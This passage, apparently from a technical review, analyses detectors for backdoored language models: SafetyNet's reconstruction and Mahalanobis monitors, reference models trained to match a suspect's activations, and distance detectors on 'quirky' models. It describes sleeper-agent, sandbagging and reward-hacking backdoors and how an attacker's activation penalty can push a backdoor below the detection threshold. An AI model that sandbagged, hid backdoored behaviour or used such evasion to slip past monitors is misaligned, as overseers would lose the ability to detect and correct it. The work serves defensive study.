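Both designs catch the part that is too strong, which the plain autoencoder copies. The codebook also catches the blend, which the memory misses, but it has twice the memory's error on the normal product. Storing more normal codes would reduce that error. For instance, an entry at (9, 0) would bring the error on that product to zero in both designs without helping either one rebuild the part that is too strong.

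Adding entries can't reveal the swap, because each part already matches a stored code exactly. The detector would need codes that describe the two parts together, which requires storing many more normal patterns. If each part had 512 normal variants that could occur in any pairing, a codebook of whole products would need 512², or 262,144, entries to rebuild normal products as accurately as 1,024 entries do for separate parts.

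## Four detectors compared on the activations of backdoored Llama models

In May 2025, Chaudhary and Barez introduced SafetyNet, a monitor that applies reconstructors directly to the activations of language models. It combines four detectors: PCA, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and Mahalanobis distance. On one Llama model, PCA did worse than guessing while Mahalanobis distance did well. This is what one would expect if PCA were reconstructing the anomalies, but the published figures are hard to interpret and support that explanation only weakly.

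### The models and the detectors

The main tests used Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion). Both models had a backdoor that made them produce harmful output when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the plant name "CalatheaOrnata". The prompts were about 50 to 60 tokens long and came from the mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) benchmark. Chaudhary and Barez also studied models trained to evade monitors, which can defeat individual detectors, but the results below come from models without that training.

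All four detectors learned only from benign inputs, but the researchers used triggered inputs to choose the layer. They compared attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others, on benign and triggered prompts, and chose layer 15 in Llama-2 and layer 13 in Llama-3 as the most informative. Someone who didn't know the trigger couldn't make that comparison, and a poor choice of layer could make a backdoor harder to detect. In the Llama-3 tests in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, the best single layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from layer 3 to layer 29, depending on the attack.

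The table shows the detectors' AUROCs on activations. A 2026 revision of the work has the same figures for Llama-3 but very different ones for Llama-2.

| Model | PCA | Variational autoencoder | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, May 2025 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2, 2026 revision | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3, both versions | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

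In the original figures, the reconstructors did better than Mahalanobis distance on Llama-2 but worse on Llama-3. In the revised figures, Mahalanobis distance did best on both models, and all three reconstructors did worse than guessing on Llama-2. A different layer or a retrained model might explain the change. Until the cause is known, the Llama-2 results can't establish which kind of detector is better.

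### Perfect accuracy with a weak AUROC

SafetyNet's accuracy on Llama-3 activations was 1.00, although its AUROC was only 0.66. Accuracy here means the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flags, so false positives don't lower it, and a monitor that flagged every input would also have an accuracy of 1.00.

SafetyNet flags an input if any one of its four detectors does, which also favours accuracy. If each detector caught half of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 94% of the triggered inputs but wrongly flag 19% of the benign ones.

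The AUROCs themselves probably come from a single threshold instead of all possible thresholds. If a detector only answers yes or no, then many pairs of inputs are tied, and each tie counts as half. With t as the share of triggered inputs flagged and f as the share of benign inputs flagged, the area becomes

AUROC = (t + 1 − f) / 2

which is the average of the share of triggered inputs caught and the share of benign inputs passed. On Llama-2, PCA caught 99.1% of the triggered inputs and passed 80% of the benign ones. The average is 0.896, which matches the original AUROC of 0.90. Mahalanobis distance caught 100%, and its AUROC of 0.63 fits if it passed 25.5% of the benign inputs. A caption gives 25.5% as the false positive rate, but in that case the formula would give 0.87.

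If this reading is right, the formula also gives the false positive rates on Llama-3, which are approximate because the published figures are rounded:

| Detector | Triggered inputs flagged | AUROC | Implied share of benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4% | 0.38 | 28% |
| Variational autoencoder | 92% | 0.78 | 36% |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.76 | 48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.89 | 22% |
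| All four together | 100% | 0.66 | 68% |

A monitor that flags two thirds of ordinary prompts would be useless, but the problem may be the thresholds. If Mahalanobis distance flagged three quarters of the benign inputs on Llama-2, its threshold was far too low, and a higher one might have separated the two groups well. Its AUROC of 0.63 therefore doesn't show that it ranked inputs badly.

### Did PCA reconstruct the triggered inputs?

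PCA flagged 4% of the triggered inputs on Llama-3 and about 28% of the benign ones. If its score is reconstruction error, these rates suggest that PCA often reconstructed triggered inputs better than benign ones. But the plots of the PCA results show each input's position along the leading directions, so the score may measure that position instead. In that case, the AUROC of 0.38 would not be evidence about reconstruction.

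Another inconsistency is that a caption gives the share of triggered Llama-3 inputs that PCA identified as 94.5%, not 4%. The formula rules out an AUROC of 0.38 if PCA caught 94.5% of these inputs, but 0.38 fits well if PCA missed 94.5% of them.

The autoencoder may also have reconstructed triggered inputs well. Another caption describes its errors on Llama-3 activations as reversed compared with its errors on attention patterns, yet the autoencoder still flagged 99.6% of the triggered inputs. If "reversed" means that triggered activations had lower errors than normal ones, the detector must have flagged unusually low errors as well as high ones. An ordinary detector, which flags only high errors, would then have missed those inputs.

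### Movement within and out of the normal subspace

Assume for now that the PCA score is reconstruction error. One hypothesis is that the trigger moves Llama-3's activations mostly within the subspace that PCA keeps. As the proof for PCA showed, reconstruction error measures only movement out of that subspace, whereas Mahalanobis distance measures both kinds. With yᵢ and λᵢ again as the displacement and the normal variance along direction i, the two scores are

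squared error = Σ yᵢ², summed over the discarded directions

Δ² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ over the kept directions + Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ over the discarded directions

The squared error here is a total, and dividing it by the number of directions would not change the ranking. Both scores include the discarded directions, but only Mahalanobis distance scales each one by its variance.

Suppose normal activations vary along two directions, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1, and PCA keeps the first. The average squared reconstruction error on normal data is the variance along the discarded direction, 0.1², or 0.01.

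| Input | Squared error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1), a typical normal input | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| (15, 0.05), far along the kept direction | 0.0025 | 5.0 |
| (3, 0.5), far along the discarded direction | 0.25 | 5.1 |

The input (15, 0.05) is five standard deviations from the mean, but its squared error is a quarter of the normal average. PCA would score it as more normal than most normal inputs, while Mahalanobis distance would flag it. Both would flag (3, 0.5).

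This hypothesis could explain why the autoencoder did better than PCA. A linear reconstructor copies (15, 0.05) as accurately as (3, 0.05). But a nonlinear autoencoder may not have learned to copy activations that far from its training data, so its error could rise where PCA's doesn't.

However, movement within the subspace can't by itself explain an AUROC below 0.5. If triggered and benign inputs differed only along the kept directions, their errors would have the same distribution and the AUROC would be 0.5. Triggered inputs must also vary less than benign ones along the discarded directions, as with the value of 0.05 in the example. This is plausible because the triggered prompts share the trigger, which may make their activations more alike. In the plots for Llama-2, the triggered inputs do form compact clusters, while the benign ones are more spread out.

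### A rival explanation

The trigger might instead move activations out of the subspace, but only along directions where normal activations hardly vary. If the example had another discarded direction, with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error on normal data would rise to 1.01. An input that moved 0.5 along the direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and was otherwise average, would have a squared error of only 0.25 but a Mahalanobis distance of 5. PCA would miss this input because the error doesn't account for how unusual a movement is.

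*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* supports this explanation. Its detector measures how activations change from one layer to the next and scales each dimension by its normal standard deviation. On backdoored models that included Llama-3, the clearest signs of misbehaviour appeared in dimensions that normally vary little. This evidence is indirect because the dimensions are individual entries of the vector, not PCA directions, and the backdoors were different. Kamoi and Kobayashi's house-number tests also support the explanation, and in their experiments pictures altered to fool the classifier also varied more than normal images along low-variance directions.

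Reporting the two sums in the Mahalanobis formula separately would show which explanation is right for Llama-3. If the sum over the kept directions separates triggered from benign inputs, the backdoor moves activations within the subspace. If the sum over the discarded directions separates them, the backdoor pushes activations out of it, and scaling the reconstruction error by direction would fix the detector without changing the reconstructor. Both explanations could also be true.

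The two-direction example makes Mahalanobis distance look more sensitive than it would be on real activations. With 4,096 directions, Δ² averages 4,096 on normal data, with a standard deviation of about 91 if the data follow a bell curve along every direction. A displacement of five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25 to Δ², which gives an AUROC of about 0.58. If PCA kept 50 directions, including the displaced one, the sum over those 50 would give an AUROC of about 0.9. The full distance's AUROC of 0.89 therefore suggests that the trigger moved activations a long way or along many directions at once.

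### Combining the two scores

Engineers who monitor factories have long used separate scores for the two kinds of movement. Hotelling's T² is the sum over the kept directions, and the squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared reconstruction error. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) describes them as the two most common statistics for this purpose, and *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using them together. In the earlier pressure-gauge example, T² would detect the overpressure and SPE the broken gauge.

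One way to combine the two scores is to raise an alarm when either is too high. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running simulated chemical plants, does this with 42 measurements and controller outputs, which PCA reduces to 23 directions. It sets both thresholds at or above the 99th percentile of the scores on normal data. It confirms a fault only when at least one score stays above its threshold for three samples in a row, which prevents many of the false alarms that brief fluctuations would cause. SafetyNet also raises an alarm when any one score is too high, but its thresholds are far more permissive.

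Another way is to merge the scores into one number. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), which deals with faults in heating and ventilation systems, credits the engineers Yue and Qin with an index that merges T² and SPE, so the idea is older than its use with neural networks. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) combined an autoencoder's reconstruction error with Mahalanobis distance in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. Other researchers had already paired reconstruction error with the distance to the nearest training codes, but that method has to search the training set for every new input.

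Denouden and colleagues had noticed that autoencoders reconstructed some abnormal digits with less error than many normal ones. They suggested that these digits lie close to the surface of images the decoder can produce, but far from the part of it that normal digits occupy. Their score adds a distance between codes to the reconstruction error:

score = M / σ_M + E / σ_E

M is the Mahalanobis distance from the input's code to the mean code of the training data, E is the reconstruction error, and the two σs are their standard deviations on normal data held back from training. Dividing by the σs stops either part from dominating the total and requires no labelled anomalies.

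They trained each autoencoder on a single handwritten digit and used the other nine digits as anomalies, with codes of 2 to 798 numbers. In their main comparison, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error for eight of the ten digits. For example, it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.912 when 3s were normal. These are the results for some of the code sizes when 2s were normal:

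| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

As the code grew from 4 to 64 numbers, the combined score stayed above 0.91 while reconstruction error alone became a much worse detector, so using the combined score makes the choice of code size less risky. With 512 or more numbers, the combined score did worse than reconstruction error alone, probably because about 5,000 training images per digit were too few to estimate how hundreds of numbers vary together.

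A monitor for language models could use the same score with PCA or an autoencoder trained on activations. It would need only one threshold, which its operator could set to allow a chosen rate of false positives on benign prompts, such as 5%. A Mahalanobis distance computed directly on the activations already covers both kinds of movement, but summing over so many directions can hide a large movement along one of them, as the calculation with 4,096 directions shows. Scoring the kept and discarded directions separately would partly avoid this problem.

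### Backdoors and errors that change activations less

MAD's triggers are distinctive words, which may make its backdoors unusually easy to detect. The 2026 revision includes tests on a backdoor from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" research that changes a model's behaviour depending on whether the prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024. SafetyNet caught 97% to 100% of triggered inputs on MAD but at most 24% on this backdoor, where no other method tested caught more than about 38%.

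The autoencoder reconstructed triggered and benign inputs almost equally well. Its average error was 0.400 on triggered inputs and 0.391 on benign ones, a gap of 0.009, compared with 0.179 on MAD. For Gemma, another open model, the average error was slightly lower on triggered inputs than on benign ones. These errors are more direct evidence of unwanted reconstruction than the PCA result on Llama-3, because they measure reconstruction itself. The autoencoder's inputs were probably attention patterns, although the revision describes them as activations, so the result may not carry over to activation monitors.

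The revision gives three possible reasons for the small gap: the texts were longer, at over 150 tokens; they were computer code, in which harmful and harmless passages look much alike; and changing one digit of a year alters the prompt very little. If the activations hardly differ, neither a better reconstructor nor Mahalanobis distance would help.

In *Unmasking Hidden Defects in AI with Anomaly Detection in LLM Representation Space*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Wagner (2025) trained an autoencoder on activations from truthful answers and used its reconstruction error to look for false ones. False answers produced high reconstruction error at particular tokens, mostly in the middle and later layers. The method detected severe factual errors more reliably than answers that were slightly wrong or incomplete.

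## A reference model trained to match a suspect model's activations

PCA and autoencoders are given the activation they have to output, so an autoencoder can copy an abnormal activation that was not in its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues instead use a second language model as the reconstructor, which receives only the prompt and has to compute the activation from it.

### From two models to a score for each prompt

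The method is for an auditor who receives a finished model, the suspect, and doesn't know what hidden behaviour to look for. The auditor also needs an anchor, a public model that is presumably clean, usually the suspect's base model or a closely related model.

Haselhorst and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and recorded the suspect's activations on them. They then fine-tuned all the anchor's weights to bring its activations closer to the suspect's. The prompts need no labels. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the training loss for one prompt is

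loss = Σ ‖rₗ − sₗ‖² / ‖sₗ‖²

where sₗ is the suspect's activation at layer l, rₗ is that of the model in training, and the sum runs over the layers. Activations grow with depth, and the division stops the deepest layers from dominating. The fine-tuned anchor is called the reference.

The auditor now runs both models on new prompts and compares their activations at the last token, before the suspect has generated anything. One score adds up the distances ‖rₗ − sₗ‖ over the layers. The other adds up 1 − cos(rₗ, sₗ), which ignores the length of the activation vectors and usually separates hidden behaviour better.

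Some mismatch remains even on ordinary prompts, so the auditor converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the mean score on benign prompts and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. The test pool has 518 groups of ten prompts. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The researchers set the threshold at 1.645, which cuts off the top 5% of a bell curve. By chance, about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed that threshold, and the highest z-score would average about 3, so a single group's score is weak evidence of a backdoor unless it is well above 3.

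### How the reference could learn the hidden behaviour

Like an autoencoder, the reference model learns to reconstruct activations, so it can miss hidden behaviour by predicting it too well. If it generalised from benign prompts to triggered ones, the mismatch between its activations and the suspect model's would disappear.

A single linear layer shows how this could happen. Suppose a backdoor changed the layer's weights from W to W + Δ. Matching the layer's outputs on benign inputs teaches the reference the part of Δ that acts on directions those inputs contain. On a new input x, the remaining mismatch is

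Δ(x − Px)

where Px is the projection of x onto the subspace that the benign inputs span. Activations in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model have 3,584 dimensions, and 10,000 varied prompts could easily span them all. Px would then equal x, and a fully trained reference would have copied the backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

Nonlinearity can prevent this. If the backdoor works through a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every benign prompt, the reference can match all the benign activations without such a unit, so training doesn't push it to learn one. Language models contain both linear and nonlinear steps, so we can't tell from the algebra whether the reference will learn the backdoor.

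The same worry has come up with older detectors in which one network imitates another. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) used prediction errors to find situations new to a learning agent, and raised the objection that a good enough predictor might match its target on any input. *Uninformed Students* (2019) trained student networks to predict a teacher's outputs on defect-free images, with the expectation that their predictions would be wrong on defects. According to *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022), the difference between student and teacher sometimes vanishes on anomalies.

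Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, attributed unwanted generalisation, where the student matches the teacher even on anomalies, to the similarity of the two networks. On colour photographs of products, a student with the teacher's architecture reached an AUROC of 0.760, and one with a very different architecture reached 0.880. On 3D scans the scores were much closer, at 0.818 and 0.833. An activation-matched reference normally shares the suspect's architecture and often its original weights, which by this argument makes unwanted generalisation more likely.

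### Results on twelve suspects

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. The table uses the cosine score.

| Hidden behaviour | Suspect | Ranking score (random order) | Trigger z | Near-miss z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
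| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.78 (0.18) | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Left-leaning policy advice for federal employees | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent: hostile output after a deployment tag | Llama-2, 7B | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
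| Jailbreak between two lines of Shakespeare | Llama-2, 7B | 0.48 (0.20) | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak by secret suffix, first model | Llama-2, 7B | 0.85 (0.31) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreak by secret suffix, second model | Llama-2, 7B | 0.80 (0.31) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | Gemma-2, 9B | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks | OLMo 3, 7B | 1.00 (0.14) | 22.5 | 8.6 |
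| Censorship of Chinese politics | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics | DeepSeek, 7B | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The ranking score (normalized discounted cumulative gain) measures how close the relevant groups are to the top of the ranking of all 518 groups. Claude judges relevance. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.15 when it ranks hundredth. The trigger z comes from prompts that contain the real trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. The near-miss z comes from prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

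Triggered prompts had z-scores of at least 7 on every suspect except the two censorship models, so the reference clearly failed to predict what the other ten suspects computed. Some backdoors scored far higher, but a z-score above 200 partly reflects how closely the models agreed on benign prompts, since a small benign spread inflates every z-score.

An auditor who didn't know the trigger would depend on the ranking, which was less consistent. For the sleeper agent, phrases about deployment ranked first, but the ranking score was only 0.40. The other two models had secret suffixes as triggers, and these are arbitrary strings that no ordinary prompt resembles. Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives exposed those models instead, at z-scores of about 4 to 6. The anchor there was Llama-2's chat model, which is not an ancestor of the suspects, and two separately trained models would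 differ somewhat on harmful requests anyway. The researchers think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift but have no formal way to distinguish it from drift.

The censorship results are modest. On Qwen2.5, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the groups, and the plain distance score gave a better ranking score of 0.54. On DeepSeek, the trigger z of 0.9 was below the threshold, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten. The Qwen test compared a base model with its chat version, so the mismatch could come from any effect of the training in between. The same comparison on Llama-2 showed no spike on these topics, which rules out an effect common to all chat training.

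Two controls suggest that the rankings are specific to each suspect. In the first, the suspects' rankings mostly scored below chance against the labels for other suspects' triggers, with exceptions among the jailbreak models. The second, described in a post about the work, *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to…*, used a model fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor. Its mismatches were smaller overall, its top four groups had no common theme, and three of the four dropped when the researchers retrained the reference on different prompts.

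Odd text can still score high even if it is unrelated to the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter suspect model generate 512 texts without a prompt, then scored them. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter book title. It ranked second with a z-score of 7.4, behind a text consisting of the number 13427.

### Why prompts close to the trigger score high

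Ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, and expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises had a z-score of 2.7, although neither sets off the backdoor. According to the post, this is because a backdoor that fires only on its trigger has to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. The suspect therefore has to detect the topic and the tone even when it answers normally, and the reference never learned to compute either.

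The model with advice for federal employees offers some support. Its trigger requires both a claim of federal employment and a question about policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers scored 3.0, which may mean that the suspect detects the two conditions separately. But the highest of 518 groups would score close to this by chance.

Fine-tuning offers a simpler explanation. About 5% of the training data for the four Qwen2.5 backdoors consisted of near-miss prompts with ordinary answers, and the suspect's activations on those prompts may have changed just because it trained on them. In one ablation, the Harry Potter score crossed the threshold within a few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor still misfired often. The researchers read this as early detection, but it would also happen if the mismatch partly reflected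 which subjects the fine-tuning had covered. According to an abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, narrowly fine-tuned models carry obvious traces of their training objective in their activations and may be unrealistic substitutes for more broadly trained models. Fine-tuning a suspect on Harry Potter prompts with only ordinary answers would separate the two explanations.

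Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem for reward hacking. Almost all of their OLMo suspect's reinforcement learning was on automatically graded coding tasks. The top-ranked group consists of prompts that reveal how an automated grader works, so the mismatch might reflect a disposition to cheat or only training in this area. This was also the suspect's only relevant group, and the researchers say the problem of groups placed close to a trigger is worst here. The perfect ranking score is therefore weak evidence that the method detects reward hacking.

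### What makes the mismatch larger or smaller

The reference did not learn the hidden behaviour from more benign data. As the number of WildChat prompts increased from 3,000 to 30,000, the scores of groups near the triggers typically rose and then levelled off. A few fell slightly after 10,000 prompts but stayed well above the threshold.

A more closely related anchor gave a stronger signal, contrary to what Rudolph and colleagues' results might suggest. Using Llama-3.1 as the anchor for two of the Qwen2.5 backdoors lowered the trigger z from 10.4 to 3.0 for the sexist replies and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the romantic advances. A related anchor probably matches benign prompts more closely, which reduces the noise more than the signal. However, the two families have activations of different sizes, so this test needed an extra layer to translate between them and matched only one layer of the model.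 Those changes may account for some of the drop in z.

The post mentions in one sentence that the researchers briefly tried teacher forcing, which normally means giving each reference layer the suspect's own activations from the previous layer instead of the reference's. This greatly reduced both the mismatch on benign inputs and the backdoor signal. With teacher forcing, each layer's input already contains whatever the trigger changed in earlier layers, so the layer only has to carry that change forward. This makes the reference more like an autoencoder and brings back some of the autoencoder's tendency to reconstruct anomalies.

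An attacker could also train the suspect with a penalty that keeps its activations close to the anchor's. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version of this penalty, applied to near-miss and ordinary prompts, pushed the "harry potter" group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of its triggers. The mildest version pushed the group to 31st, with a z-score of 1.64, and the backdoor still fired 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades detection loses the backdoor, but an attacker who needs it to work only occasionally might accept the mildest penalty. They tested no other backdoor this way.

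### Hidden behaviour that passes between models

Other experiments show that a model can acquire hidden behaviour by imitating another model on unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students, built on the same base model, only to match the teacher's token probabilities on number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In a similar experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

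*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that such transfer disappears when training adjusts all of a student's weights, as activation matching does, instead of only small matrices added to them, as LoRA does. But the students in that study learned simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, from text the teacher had generated. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) found that when all the weights were adjusted, training on generated text passed on almost none of a backdoor. Matching the teacher's probabilities on benign prompts passed on part of it, especially when the trigger consisted of words common in the training text.

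A teacher's activations contain even more information about it than its probabilities do, so a reference model trained to match the activations might also inherit part of a backdoor. This would shrink the mismatch without removing it, which is consistent with the high trigger scores in the table. Giving the reference model the trigger and seeing whether it misbehaves would test this directly.

Models other than language models can also generalise to unseen anomalies. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a student network for a particle collider that closely reproduced its teacher's anomaly scores on four kinds of simulated event the student had not seen in training. The student had to predict only one number per event, which is much easier than matching every layer of a language model.

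### Narrow triggers and common behaviour

The experiments show only that matching can fail to generalise to hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger that the benign prompts rarely or never activate. A suspect that subtly misled people in everyday conversations would do so on the WildChat prompts too, and the reference would learn to match it. Haselhorst and colleagues state this limit and add that such behaviour would not be a stealthy backdoor, but an auditor would still want to know about it.

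The sandbagging model provides the closest test of a common behaviour. It answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, so its unusual behaviour appears across a familiar type of question. The reference still failed to match it, with a z-score of 12.7 for the multiple-choice group. This extends the result further if the WildChat sample contained many such questions, because the reference would then have failed to learn a behaviour it had been trained on. If the sample contained almost none, this is another case of a narrow trigger.

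The method also misses behaviour that the anchor shares with the suspect model. A reader of the post pointed out that if both models censor the same topic, the censorship cancels out when they are compared. Several anchors would not help if they all inherited the behaviour from a common source.

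## Distance-based detectors tested on language models with planted odd behaviour

Distance-based detectors don't reconstruct anything, so they can't miss an anomaly by reconstructing it too well. Researchers have trained language models to behave oddly under known conditions and tested these detectors on them, with results ranging from near-perfect detection to no better than chance.

### The same output for a different reason

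Much of this work addresses mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem Paul Christiano set out in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.) Suppose a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it might predict the same picture because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The two predictions look identical, so a detector could tell them apart only by examining the computation that produced them.

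The detector starts with trusted inputs, on which the model produces its output for the normal reason. When a new input leads to the same kind of output, the detector has to determine whether the model produced it for that same reason. The input's appearance isn't enough to tell, because a model can process a harmless prompt abnormally and a strange one normally. Christiano suggested backdoors as a test case because the experimenter knows which inputs trigger them.

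Measuring distances between activations is the simplest approach to this problem. It assumes that an unusual reason puts the activations in an unusual place.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer questions in two ways. They used 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a fallible rule if it contained Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, for example, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high. For reviews, Bob's answer is "positive" if the text contains any of 2,000 positive words. Bob's answers are often right, so a single answer may not reveal whether it came from his rule.

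To detect Bob, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the answers to Alice's easiest questions. They combined the probes' outputs into one list per prompt and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the average list for those questions. They then tested whether this distance could distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. With the best kinds of probe, the average AUROC was 0.95.

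Every normal prompt in this task contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by responding to the name's absence. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character. They fitted the detectors to prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with twelve other names for each character. On Mistral 7B, this change lowered the accuracy of Mahalanobis distance or left it unchanged on every set of questions except modular addition.

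Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, including Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. An earlier EleutherAI update on the same project gives 0.871 for Mistral. The table shows AUROCs by type of question, with the middle columns averaged over all the detectors that score one prompt at a time.

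| Questions | Mistral, all detectors | Llama, all detectors | Llama, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.541 |
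| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.532 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.365 |

Llama's average of 0.741 describes none of these results well. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.993 on arithmetic and 0.489 on everything else.

Some of the failures came from the model or the data rather than the detector. On hemispheres, implication and science, Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two characters, so there was little to detect. The science set was also flawed, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Leaving out these three sets raises Llama's average to 0.857. But on populations and sentiment the model did follow Bob's rules, and Mahalanobis distance still did little or no better than guessing. In a second update, EleutherAI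 called the results discouraging and lowered the work's priority.

### How far apart the two groups must be

The same update identifies a good predictor of success, the separation between Alice's and Bob's activations at a given layer:

separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / V

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts, and V is the total variance, summed over all dimensions. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

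A rough calculation gives almost the same range. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and follow a bell curve with equal variance in every direction, and that Bob's prompts shift the mean without changing the spread. At a separation of 0.01, the two means are 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe along the direction of the shift would distinguish the groups almost perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only 0.62, because it adds up random variation from all the other directions. At a separation of 0.1, its AUROC would be 0.999. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the agreement may be partly luck.

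The sentiment results suggest that this kind of dilution happens. Johnston and colleagues also tested quantum entropy, a score that uses a whole batch of unlabelled test prompts. It gives extra weight to the direction in which the batch varies most compared with trusted data. It reached 0.789 on Llama's sentiment questions and 0.975 on Mistral's. The activations therefore contained a usable difference between Alice and Bob, which Mahalanobis distance had mostly missed on Llama. But quantum entropy reached only 0.538 on Llama's population questions. It also needs a batch with enough anomalies to reveal a direction, so it can't be relied on to catch the first anomaly.

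### A distance score that covers every layer

The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, LCF for short, avoids having to choose a layer. At the last token of the prompt, it takes the change δ in the activation from one layer to the next and computes

s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry of δ on normal prompts. This gives one score per layer, or between 28 and 48 scores for the models tested. LCF then measures the Mahalanobis distance of this list of scores from its normal mean. An unusually small change at a layer therefore counts as abnormal too.

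Calibration requires only 200 clean examples. These are too few to estimate how thousands of entries vary together, so LCF treats the entries separately and models correlations only between layers. To set the threshold, it scores each calibration example against the other 199 and uses the 90th percentile of those scores. This should produce 10% false positives, but the average in the backdoor tests was 12% to 16%, depending on the model. The examples must also come from the setting being monitored, since general instructions did not work as calibration data for emails or questions about code.

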